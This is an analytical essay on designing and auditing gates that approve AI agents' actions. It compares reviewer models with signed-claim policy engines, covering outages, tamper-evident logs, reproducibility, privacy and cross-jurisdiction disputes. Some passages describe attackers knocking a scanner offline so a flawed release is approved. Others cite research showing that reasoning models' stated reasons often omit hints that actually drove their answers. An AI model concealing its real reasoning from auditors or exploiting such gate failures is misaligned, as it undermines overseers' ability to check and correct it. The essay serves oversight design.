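Some outages will happen whatever the design, so an organisation needs to decide beforehand what its gate will do during one. Otherwise, whoever is most eager to get back to work will decide, and that person can switch the gate off.

A second vendor's model can serve as a fallback for a reviewer model. It is more useful as a backup during an outage than as a second opinion, because the two models can make the same mistakes even if they are rarely offline at the same time. The shop would have to test the second model on labelled cases first, since its rates of wrong approvals and wrong blocks will differ from the first model's.

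Fixed rules are another fallback. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, rules forbidding an action apply in every mode, including the one that skips all other checks. Another mode allows reading within the project and using tools approved in advance, and blocks anything that would normally need a person's permission. An agent in that mode could continue routine work during an outage while releases wait. The shop would have to leave general command interpreters off the approved list.

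With signed claims, the fallback can depend on which fact is missing. The shop might use a second scanner if its usual one is offline, accept an hour-old code review for a change to a product description, and refuse any change to the payment system without a fresh test result.

No fallback should make dangerous actions easier than they are during normal operation. If the gate automatically approved releases whenever the scanner failed to respond, an attacker could get a flawed release approved by knocking the scanner offline.

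## Checking a decision afterwards

Suppose that six months after its release, version 4.2 turns out to expose customers' home addresses. An auditor reviewing the gate's approval may want to confirm what the gate decided and on what evidence, to reproduce the decision, or to learn whether it was right. These are separate tasks, because a company can keep every document behind a decision and still be unable to reproduce it, and a reproducible decision can still be wrong.

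### Re-verifying a signed release

Signed claims make the first two tasks fairly easy. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub records the decision, the original attestations and the rule it applied. With that record, a third party can repeat most of the hub's work without trusting the shop or its agent.

1. The auditor checks the signature on each of the three attestations, using the public key that each service had at the time.
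2. The auditor confirms that all three contain int-7f3a, the identifier for this release, and that the hub decided before they expired at 12:05.
3. The auditor runs the Cedar rule again on the signed findings. If the result differs from the recorded decision, either the hub made a mistake or someone has changed the record.
4. The auditor checks the entry's place in the log, to find out whether anyone has altered the history since.

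The auditor needs the rule that applied on the day of the release. If the shop has since raised its coverage threshold to 95%, version 4.2 would fail the current rule because its tests ran 94.2% of the code.

The log check matters because signatures alone cannot rule out backdating. Someone who steals the testing service's key next year could sign a false attestation with the old identifier and expiry time, then replace the real one with it. The false attestation's signature would be valid, so the auditor needs separate evidence of what the record originally contained.

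### Hash chains and Merkle trees

That evidence comes from hashes, the technical name for the fingerprints that tie payment mandates together. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(entry<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here H is the hash function and h<sub>i</sub> is the hash of entry number i. If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes, so the hashes stored for entry 501 and every later entry no longer fit. Because the shop runs the log, it could recompute the chain from entry 500 onwards. An outsider who has kept a copy of one recent hash can detect this, because the rewritten chain will not match it.

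Checking an old entry this way is slow because the auditor must recompute the hash of every later entry up to the saved hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the log hashes each one, then combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two, and the two into one root, which it signs and publishes. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the shop supplies the hash of the fourth entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. The auditor hashes the third entry, combines the result with these three hashes in that order, and checks that the final value matches the published root.

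Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs about log<sub>2</sub> n hashes. A log of a million entries, just under 2<sup>20</sup>, needs 20. The manual for Quipu-Log, a logging tool, gives the size of such a proof as 640 bytes. The auditor can therefore check one release without receiving the other 999,999 records, many of which may concern other people.

### The web's certificate logs

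The web already uses Merkle trees to watch its certificate authorities. Outsiders found Fina's mistaken certificates in the public logs of this system, called Certificate Transparency. An authority first sends the logs a draft certificate that browsers will not accept. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours. The authority includes the timestamps in the final certificate. Monitors, which anyone can run, fetch new entries and alert website owners to certificates for their domains. They can also check that each new version of a log still contains everything in the previous one.

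A log cannot show an event that nobody entered, and no Merkle tree can fix that. Chrome and Safari address this weakness by requiring at least two timestamps. An authority can still skip the logs, but those browsers will then reject its certificate. The shop could do the same by having its live service refuse any release without timestamps from two independent logs.

A day's delay would be a problem for agents, because a release could do damage before its entry appeared. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, would make proof of entry part of the certificate. An action gate could similarly wait for proof of entry before allowing a production release, though this would slow the release somewhat.

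Somebody also has to watch the logs, as the long delay in noticing Fina's certificates showed. Millions of people have an interest in web certificates, but perhaps only the hosting company and the card processor would regularly read a shop's release log.

### Whether the decision was right

All four of the auditor's checks can pass even if a signed claim is false or the shop's rule never required a check for exposed personal data. The trail shows only that the hub followed its rule. To find out whether the issuers were right and the rule was sensible, the auditor needs other evidence, such as the results of rerunning the tests on an archived copy of the code.

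*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes dividing the work of checking a decision among evidence producers, verifiers and adjudicators, much as financial auditing does. At the shop, the testing service would produce evidence, an outside auditor would verify it, and a committee would decide how much evidence a release needs and settle conflicts. Separating these roles matters because a testing service that audited itself could repeat its own mistake, and an auditor who set the coverage threshold would have a reason to defend it. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not test whether this division catches more errors.

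Srivastava and Sah also give an example of why the evidence has to be planned in advance. Two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout and recorded each time a doctor overruled it, while the other has only the accuracy figure. Only the first can show what difference the model made. The equivalent for an action gate is to record blocked actions as well as approved ones, and to follow up on a sample of both. Otherwise nobody can estimate how often the gate wrongly approves or blocks an action.

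### What a reviewer model leaves behind

A company that uses a reviewer model can keep the full input, the model's version and settings, the verdict and any stated reason. It can sign this record and put it in the same kind of log. An auditor can then confirm the reviewer's input and verdict roughly as reliably as with signed claims, although the input may include statements that nobody verified.

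An auditor investigating exposed addresses needs to know why an action was approved, but may find no stated reason. Most of auto mode's approvals come from its first stage, which gives no reason. Trębacz and colleagues describe a rationale that accompanies each denial by Auto-review, not each approval.

### Running the model again

Reproducing the verdict is harder. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a number called the temperature sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely next word. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the same input should then, in theory, always give the same output.

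In practice, rerunning the same AI judge does not always reproduce its verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models judge which of two answers to a prompt was better. Each model judged every pair ten times, at temperature zero and with its version unchanged. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. The likely causes include tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the provider's computers are handling, though the study did not isolate the causes.

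The flips were concentrated in close cases. Among cases where Gemini's judgment flipped at all, the flip rate was about 40%, yet its overall rankings of the models hardly changed. The stable rankings are reassuring for someone comparing models, but not for an auditor, who will mostly examine disputed decisions.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) also found differences between models. Three newer models marked 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times each at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement across the repeated marks was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Neither study involved approving an agent's actions, so a gate's reviewer could be more or less consistent than these figures suggest.

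An auditor can partly overcome this by running the reviewer many times. If it approves version 4.2 in 48 of 50 runs, the original approval was typical of the model, and the fault probably lies in its instructions or its information. If it approves in only 3, the shop was unlucky. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, estimated how many runs this takes, using two small OpenAI models and 29 deliberately close comparisons. On average, the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the majority verdict from 50 with 95% probability. Those runs used the default temperature, at which verdicts differed from the majority 13.6% of the time.

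Reruns are possible only while the model is available. Ayyagari had planned to include an older version of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew it during the study. An auditor who arrives six months after a release could easily have the same problem. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can archive a copy, but a customer of auto mode depends on Anthropic to keep the old reviewer available. The shop can store the Cedar rule for version 4.2, which is a few lines of text, together with the engine that runs it.

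### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Even when a reviewer gives a reason, something else may have produced the verdict. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to an exam question and seeing whether the model switches to the answer it suggests. If the model switches, the hint presumably influenced the answer, and an honest account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

An AI agent's account of its decision often leaves out something that influenced it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, revealed their use of hints in 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 open-weight models, in which faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size. The results may differ partly because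 the two studies scored the reasoning differently, the problem named in the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). Reasoning models still do better than other models on such tests, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

Better verdicts do not guarantee better explanations. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports work in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. A vendor that trains its reviewer only to make correct decisions could therefore get less truthful explanations from it.

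Answering exam questions with planted hints differs from reviewing commands, so these percentages don't measure the share of a reviewer's reasons that are false. But an auditor can test a particular reason directly. For example, if the stated reason for blocking a release was that the engineer had not asked for one, the auditor can add a clear request to the saved input and run the model again several times. If the model still blocks the release, the missing request was not the whole explanation.

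### A reason that someone can contest

Supporters of reviewer models can reply that a stated reason is valuable even if it is an imperfect account of what happened inside the model. Trębacz and colleagues accept that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". That expressivity is useful to the person whose action Auto-review blocks. The stated reason might be that the engineer asked to clean up old branches, and that deleting shared ones could destroy colleagues' work. The engineer can then answer that the colleagues have left, or that the request was meant to include shared branches.

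A policy engine's refusal gives the engineer much less to argue with. The engine can report that the scanner found one high-severity flaw where the rule allows none. The engineer can dispute the scan or ask someone to change the rule, but arguing that the rule makes no sense in this case won't affect the decision, because the engine checks only the rule's six conditions.

This is a strong reply where the decision depends on context. Courts similarly ask whether a judge's written reasons are accurate and sufficient to support the ruling, not whether they include everything the judge thought. The engineer's answer about the branches is useful whatever made the model block the command.

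The reviewer's stated reason works less well for diagnosing mistakes. If the shop rewrites the reviewer's instructions to fix a reason that had no effect on the verdict, the mistake will come back. And people harmed by a wrong approval, such as the customers whose addresses leaked, may have no stated reason to contest.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the systems work. Companies that supply or use these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so the rules could cover an agent that turns down loan applications, but probably not one that releases a shop's software.

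These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 does not require a log that outsiders can check for tampering, or a decision that anyone can reproduce, so both designs could comply with it. A company that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted them by the time someone noticed a fault like the one in version 4.2. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A company that simply passed on a reviewer model's stated reason might be giving them an inaccurate explanation.

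Liability also requires someone to answer for the action. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the law must be able to tie everything an agent does to a human principal, as banks must identify the customers behind transactions. They point out that agents can copy themselves, work in swarms and disappear once a task is over. By the time anyone investigates, a signed delegation chain may be the only remaining link between a deleted sub-agent and the person it worked for.

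### Mandates in a payment dispute

Such records could settle a dispute over a payment. Suppose the customer who wanted running shoes receives a pair that cost $180 and demands a refund. If the signed mandate set a limit of $120, the credential provider should have refused to issue the token and is probably at fault. If the mandate allowed $180 and the customer signed it, the shop has good evidence that the customer approved that price, though the customer may not have read the screen closely. If the agent's provider signed instead, the shop's evidence is much weaker.

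A mandate starts from the agent's interpretation of a request, so resolving a dispute about that interpretation requires a record from before the mandate. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The paper, an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, proposes linking four kinds of record with a shared identifier.

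| Record | What it captures | Use in the flight dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies and approvals | Whether the user asked for a cheap fare |
| Delegation | Who passed which powers to whom, and with what limits | Whether the price limit reached the booking agency |
| Authorisation transition | Changes in what an agent may do | Whether the user later approved a higher price |
| Action | What happened where the action took effect | Which ticket the airline's system sold, and to whom |

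Services keep their own records of the requests they receive, so an investigator does not have to rely on the agent's own account. The scheme still fails if a service refuses to record what it did, or if all the operators collude. AP2 leaves dispute procedures to others, so it is not yet clear how much weight a bank or card network would give these records.

### The privacy cost

The records that would help the traveller also reveal a lot about them. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes someone who tells an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's records could show the illness, the budget and the plan to leave, whereas browsing history might show that this person visited some airline websites.

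Flanagan wrote after the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, where identifying agents was a recurring theme. The agenda included a session on auditing agents, with an item on privacy and scope. Flanagan's main worry is that identifiers introduced to establish trust in agents will let separate services link one person's activities. A service can often verify that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted that authority.

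Websites have reason to want more than that, because when many people use the same agent, blocking it over one abusive user also shuts out everyone else. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that sites can now use a hashed user ID to act against a single account behind a shared agent. If every site received the same ID for the same person, the ID could also become the kind of tracking tool that Flanagan fears.

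Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to limit the exposure, each of which makes auditing harder.

- A public log can hold only a hash of a conversation, with the text stored privately. The entry still reveals that something happened at a particular time, and once the company deletes the text, an auditor cannot recover it from the hash.
- An agent can use a different identifier with each service. The airline and the booking agency then cannot link their records, and neither can an investigator unless someone keeps the key that connects them.
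- The shared identifier can be encrypted so that only a chosen auditor can read it, which gives that auditor a view across all the services.

Reviewer models make this conflict worse. An auditor can rerun the release policy with six facts about version 4.2, none of them personal, but to rerun a reviewer model, the auditor needs everything the model received, including the user's messages. Keeping those messages longer for an audit gives someone more time to steal them from the company.

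## When institutions disagree about what to allow

Two institutions' gates can receive the same accurate evidence, apply their rules correctly and still make opposite decisions. Whether this needs fixing depends on what the institutions disagree about.

Institutions may disagree about facts. One register might list a doctor's licence as active while another, updated more recently, lists it as suspended. Better evidence can settle this. Institutions can also accept the same facts but apply different rules, as when one hospital lets nurses order a drug and another requires a doctor. More evidence will not settle this, because neither hospital has made a mistake. They may also disagree about authority, meaning who is entitled to make the rule or certify the fact. A hospital might reject a foreign medical board's signature without doubting that it is genuine.

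When gates use signed claims, a short formula separates facts from rules:

decision<sub>v</sub> = P<sub>v</sub>(C<sub>v</sub>)

Here v is a verifier, C<sub>v</sub> is the set of claims it accepts and P<sub>v</sub> is its policy. An auditor can run one institution's claims through the other's policy. If the decision changes, the policies differ. If it stays the same, the institutions disagree because they accepted different claims. The formula cannot settle a dispute about whose policy should count.

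### One prescription and two pharmacies

Salfeld-Nebgen's prescribing example has one hub with one policy. Suppose instead that two pharmacies on opposite sides of a state border each run their own gate. The northern state allows up to 30 days of an opioid painkiller, while the southern state limits a first opioid prescription to seven days. A clinic's agent orders ten days of the painkiller for a patient who has just had surgery and could collect it from either pharmacy.

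| Fact | Source | Value | Northern rule | Southern rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's registration | Licensing authority | Valid for this drug | Must be valid | Must be valid |
| Drug interactions | Interaction checker | None found | None allowed | None allowed |
| Patient's age | Patient record | 34 | At least 18 | At least 18 |
| Earlier opioid prescriptions | Patient record | None | Not relevant | If none, the seven-day limit applies |
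| Length of supply | The order itself | 10 days | At most 30 days | At most 7 days |

The northern pharmacy fills the order and the southern one refuses it. Each has followed its own state's law, and an inspector from either state can confirm this by checking the signatures and running the rule again. The agent can also see from the refusal what to change. It can ask the doctor to approve seven days instead, or send the patient north.

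Each hub issues its own request identifier, so the agent would have to collect two sets of attestations to the same facts. But neither pharmacy would learn what the other had dispensed. The agent could obtain seven days of the drug in the south and ten in the north, and every check would pass. To prevent this, the pharmacies would need a shared record of what each has dispensed, like the shared service that EMVCo proposed for spending limits.

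### The same order before one reviewer model

Suppose both pharmacies use the same vendor's reviewer model, with a single instruction to approve orders that are lawful and medically reasonable. The model has to work out which state's law applies. If it applies the seven-day limit everywhere, the northern patient loses three days of pain relief that the law allows. If it applies the 30-day limit everywhere, the southern pharmacy breaks the law.

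Giving the model each pharmacy's policy as text removes most of this problem. The southern pharmacy could write "no more than seven days for a first opioid prescription", and the model should then reach the same two decisions as the policy engines. The model might do better than the engines if the southern state's law allows a longer supply when the doctor documents a medical need. It can read the doctor's note and judge whether "patient lives far away" is a medical need, while a policy engine can only confirm that the doctor signed a statement of need.

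The model may still misread a policy or decide two identical orders differently, which a policy engine will not do. The pharmacies also control only part of its instructions. Let V be the set of actions that the vendor's own unchangeable instructions permit, and L<sub>v</sub> the set that pharmacy v's policy permits:

allowed<sub>v</sub> = V ∩ L<sub>v</sub>

An action can go ahead only if both the vendor and the institution allow it. If the vendor blocks every first opioid order for more than seven days, the northern pharmacy has to follow the southern rule, even if its own policy allows longer orders.

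### Letting each verifier choose

Under federation, each pharmacy, as the verifier, decides whose claims to accept and what else to require. Blaze and colleagues described this locality of control thirty years ago. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index, designed for a much larger scale, where any agent can look up another. The design comes from NANDA, a project that brings together researchers from MIT and companies such as Cisco and Dell. For each agent, the index holds only a record of up to 120 bytes, which points to a longer signed description of what the agent can do.

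The issuers that sign these descriptions work in trust zones, each covering one domain. Medicine could be one zone and banking another. Two zones can cross-sign, which means each zone's authority vouches for the other's key. A pharmacy that trusts its own country's medical zone could then verify a doctor from a neighbouring country without first contacting that country's medical board.

Raskar and colleagues describe the index as a "quilt" of registries. A government or company can register its agents directly in the index, or govern its own registry and have the index redirect enquiries there. They acknowledge that local control will leave the index with poorer information about the agents whose operators control them most tightly.

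Cross-signing can also extend trust further than a verifier intended. If the northern zone vouches for the southern one, which vouches for a third, a northern pharmacy may accept issuers it has never heard of. The pharmacy can avoid this by limiting how many links it will follow and which subjects each zone may certify.

When a public service in one European Union member state requires electronic identification, it must also accept digital identity wallets from the others. This establishes who the person is, but states can still have different rules on what that person may do. Prescriptions are treated similarly. A 2011 EU directive requires member states to recognise each other's prescriptions, but it exempts drugs that need a special prescription, such as many narcotics, and leaves national rules on dispensing in place.

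Wide recognition can also weaken privacy, because a credential that works everywhere may make its holder easier to follow. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that no central planner can gather it all. The southern pharmacist, for example, may know that someone stole prescription forms from a nearby clinic last week, and can demand an extra signature from that clinic the same day. Hayek's argument supports local control but not fixed rules in particular, since a pharmacy with its own reviewer model could add a one-sentence warning about the theft to the model's instructions.

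The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which several authorities overlap. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized American police departments often did better at patrols than large ones, while crime laboratories benefited from a larger scale. By analogy, pharmacies could decide for themselves which orders to fill but share the expensive technical parts, such as revocation lists and signature standards. NANDA divides the work similarly, with a common index and separately governed registries.

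### The case for a shared standard

A patient might reasonably object to being treated differently at two pharmacies ten miles apart when the doctor, drug and operation are the same. A shared standard treats like cases alike and gives people one set of expectations to learn. But it is hard to agree on which cases are alike. State law makes the pharmacy's location relevant, so the two orders differ legally even though the patient's pain is the same.

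A shared standard also makes it harder to look for a lenient approver. In a federation, an operator whose agent fails one safety assessment can apply to another issuer, a practice called issuer shopping. Suppose ten issuers each wrongly certify 2% of unsafe agents, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them certifies a given unsafe agent is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18%

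This assumes that the issuers are equally careful. If one relaxes its checks to win customers, as TRUSTe had an incentive to do, operators can go straight to it. Verifiers can limit this by accepting only a few issuers for each subject, or by requiring issuers to publish refusals so that the next issuer an operator approaches knows about them. Both remedies reduce the freedom that makes federation attractive.

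Supporters of a central reviewer can also argue that a shared standard can accommodate local differences. Auto mode already lets each customer describe its trusted systems and write its own blocks and exceptions. Similarly, a vendor could keep one well-tested method for interpreting medical orders while each pharmacy supplies its state's law.

A central reviewer prevents customers from shopping around only if everyone has to use it. If several vendors compete, a customer can switch to a more permissive reviewer. A regulator could stop this by requiring a particular standard, but whoever writes that standard controls every pharmacy's decisions.

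### The parts customers cannot change

The fixed part of auto mode's instructions contains policy choices. For example, Anthropic has the reviewer treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. That is a sensible default, but in some offices everyone understands such a question from the boss as an order. A customer there could write an exception, but the instructions have no slot for changing how the reviewer interprets consent in general.

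OpenAI draws a similar line for its models as a whole. In its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants them to behave, OpenAI has since October 2026 asked them to serve what people value within firm boundaries that it sets. These boundaries can protect the public from a dangerous customer, but a hospital that disagrees with one has to persuade OpenAI or choose another supplier.

Publishing the fixed instructions would let customers see what they are accepting. Customers could also ask for notice of changes and a period in which the old version remains available, though these measures would not give them a vote on the instructions.

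### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) went to court in a dispute about how much control a vendor should have over how a customer uses its model. Reviewer models and action gates raise the same question of control, though the dispute did not concern either.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of its Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such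 warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The Department replied that the government, not a supplier, decides how to conduct lawful military operations. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the Department, and that the Department could choose from many other vendors that had never raised these concerns. Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

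The parties disagreed about a fact (whether Claude was reliable enough), a rule (whether the two uses should be off limits) and authority (who should decide). Authority was the hardest to compromise on, because a contract that let Anthropic forbid a lawful use, however narrow the ban, would give it some say over military decisions.

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The judge also rejected the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. According to undisputed evidence, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it, could not see the Department's prompts, and had no technical means of enforcing the two bans. The Department and its cloud providers also tested each new version before use.

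A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under the other law. It upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Department unsure that the model would perform as needed. In the California case, neither side disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

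Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority relied on Anthropic's training of each new version, because the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Even a customer that freezes its current model will eventually need a replacement, and the vendor decides how to train it.

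Differences between the two laws explain much of the conflict. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law in the appeal covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals majority held that the broader law requires no bad motive, and said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. But it rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim in the appeal, finding that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported regulation.

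Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the broader law was also aimed at deliberate and deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It warns that the government could now use the law to pressure suppliers into dropping ordinary licence terms.

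The appeal may not be over, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

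For an action gate, the evidence about what each party could do matters more than who wins the dispute. Anthropic had less control over Claude on the Pentagon's systems than a vendor has over a reviewer model it hosts.

| Form of control | Claude on the Pentagon's systems | A reviewer hosted by its vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Train the next version | Yes, but the Department tested it before use | Yes, and customers may not be able to test it first |
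| Change or stop the current version | No | Yes |
| See what users ask for | No | Its computers receive the requests |

A hospital that uses a hosted reviewer therefore has more reason than the Pentagon did to ask how its vendor might influence decisions, but far less bargaining power. It could keep its most important rules in its own policy engine, where a vendor's update cannot change them, and use the reviewer only to block additional actions. But if the hospital's agent runs on a vendor's model, the vendor can still influence which actions the agent proposes or refuses to attempt, even if federated checks decide which proposed actions are allowed.

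The dispute also gives some support to vendor limits. Anthropic's bans would have restrained a very powerful customer, which a supplier that must accept every lawful use cannot do. Neither gate design determines whether a private company should have the authority to restrain an elected government in this way.

### What it costs to have many authorities

Pharmacies that choose their own issuers and rules need a common vocabulary. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the interaction checker signs claims that it has cleared the drug for interactions and that the drug is a controlled substance. Both claims are conclusions rather than raw facts. "Controlled substance" is a legal category that differs between countries, and "cleared" depends on how serious an interaction the checker will tolerate. A pharmacy in another country could accept both claims as genuine and still apply the wrong law.

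Salfeld-Nebgen's hub adds the source's name when two services use the same field name. That keeps the values apart, but it doesn't reveal when the services mean different things by that name. Claims are easier to use across institutions when they contain the drug, the dose and the interactions found, because each pharmacy can then apply its own categories. However, such claims disclose more about the patient.

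A reviewer model can handle mixed vocabularies more easily than a policy engine. It may recognise that a foreign record uses another name for the same drug, or that "ten days" and "forty tablets" describe the same order. But if it makes a wrong match, the record may not show the mistake, whereas a policy engine will usually refuse an order containing a term it does not recognise.

Federation can also exclude people whose institutions do not issue signatures. Salfeld-Nebgen's policy, for example, requires a signed receipt for a transferred patient's records. A small clinic that keeps paper records cannot supply one, so the gate would block the prescription even if the records are accurate and the need is urgent. The EU's experience with its wallet suggests that such gaps can last for years.

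A model could read a scanned letter from the clinic. This would help honest patients, but a scanned letter is easier to forge than a signature made with a private key. It would be safer to let a pharmacist phone the clinic and sign a statement that its staff confirmed the record. This takes staff time, and unless someone pays for it, the patients with the fewest credentials will wait longest.

### Disputes that cross borders

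Suppose the northern pharmacy fills the order, the patient takes the drug home to the south, and it causes serious harm. The doctor works in one state, the company that runs the agent is based in a second, and the pharmacy is in a third. Signed records can show what each of them did. Raskar and colleagues argue that without a transparent log, nobody can assign blame when agents misbehave across borders. But even with a log, someone still has to decide which state's law applies and which court should hear the case.

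*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to handle disagreement when people each have their own set of AI agents and a lasting record of tasks and commitments. The agents should reconcile conflicting records that belong to the same person. When the conflicting records belong to different people, the agents should agree on what they can and write down what remains in dispute. Commitments need both parties' signatures, and people arbitrate any remaining disagreements.

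The clinic and the southern pharmacy could use the same procedure. Suppose the patient took codeine after a dental operation six years ago, so the clinic argues that the new order is not a first opioid prescription. Both sides could sign a record that they agree on the patient's history but disagree about what "first" means. A person at the state's pharmacy board would then only have to answer that question, instead of reading a long exchange between agents. Liu says the framework extends from individuals to organisations, but the working implementation covers only the agents of a single owner.

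An experiment in the same paper gives a reason to keep the two sides' decisions separate at first. Liu gave a language model incorrect claims from another source and measured how often it adopted them.

| Condition | Answers that adopted the wrong claim |
|---|---|
| The model could check the claim fully | 4.2% |
| Limited checking, claim arrived first | 54.2% |
| Limited checking, claim arrived after the model had fixed its own answer | 31.6% |

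The results come from 1,908 trials with one model, and Liu treats them as exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed. If they hold more widely, a pharmacy's reviewer should record its own decision before seeing another pharmacy's, and so should any model that helps an arbitrator. Being able to check the facts mattered even more than the order in which claims arrived.

Ruan's proposal for a collectively run tribunal would give agents a standing forum, but a private tribunal cannot permit what the law forbids. The clinic and the pharmacies can let an arbitrator decide who pays for a mistaken order, but not whether to allow a ten-day supply where state law allows seven, because they have no power to allow it themselves. Only a court can decide what the southern law means, and only the legislature can change it.

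The parties can settle the avoidable questions before the agent acts. Their contract could name the records that count as evidence, the person who hears a dispute and the deadline for an answer. It could also require the agent to check the law where the pharmacy hands over the drug, and to tell the patient if another state's law would have led to a different decision.
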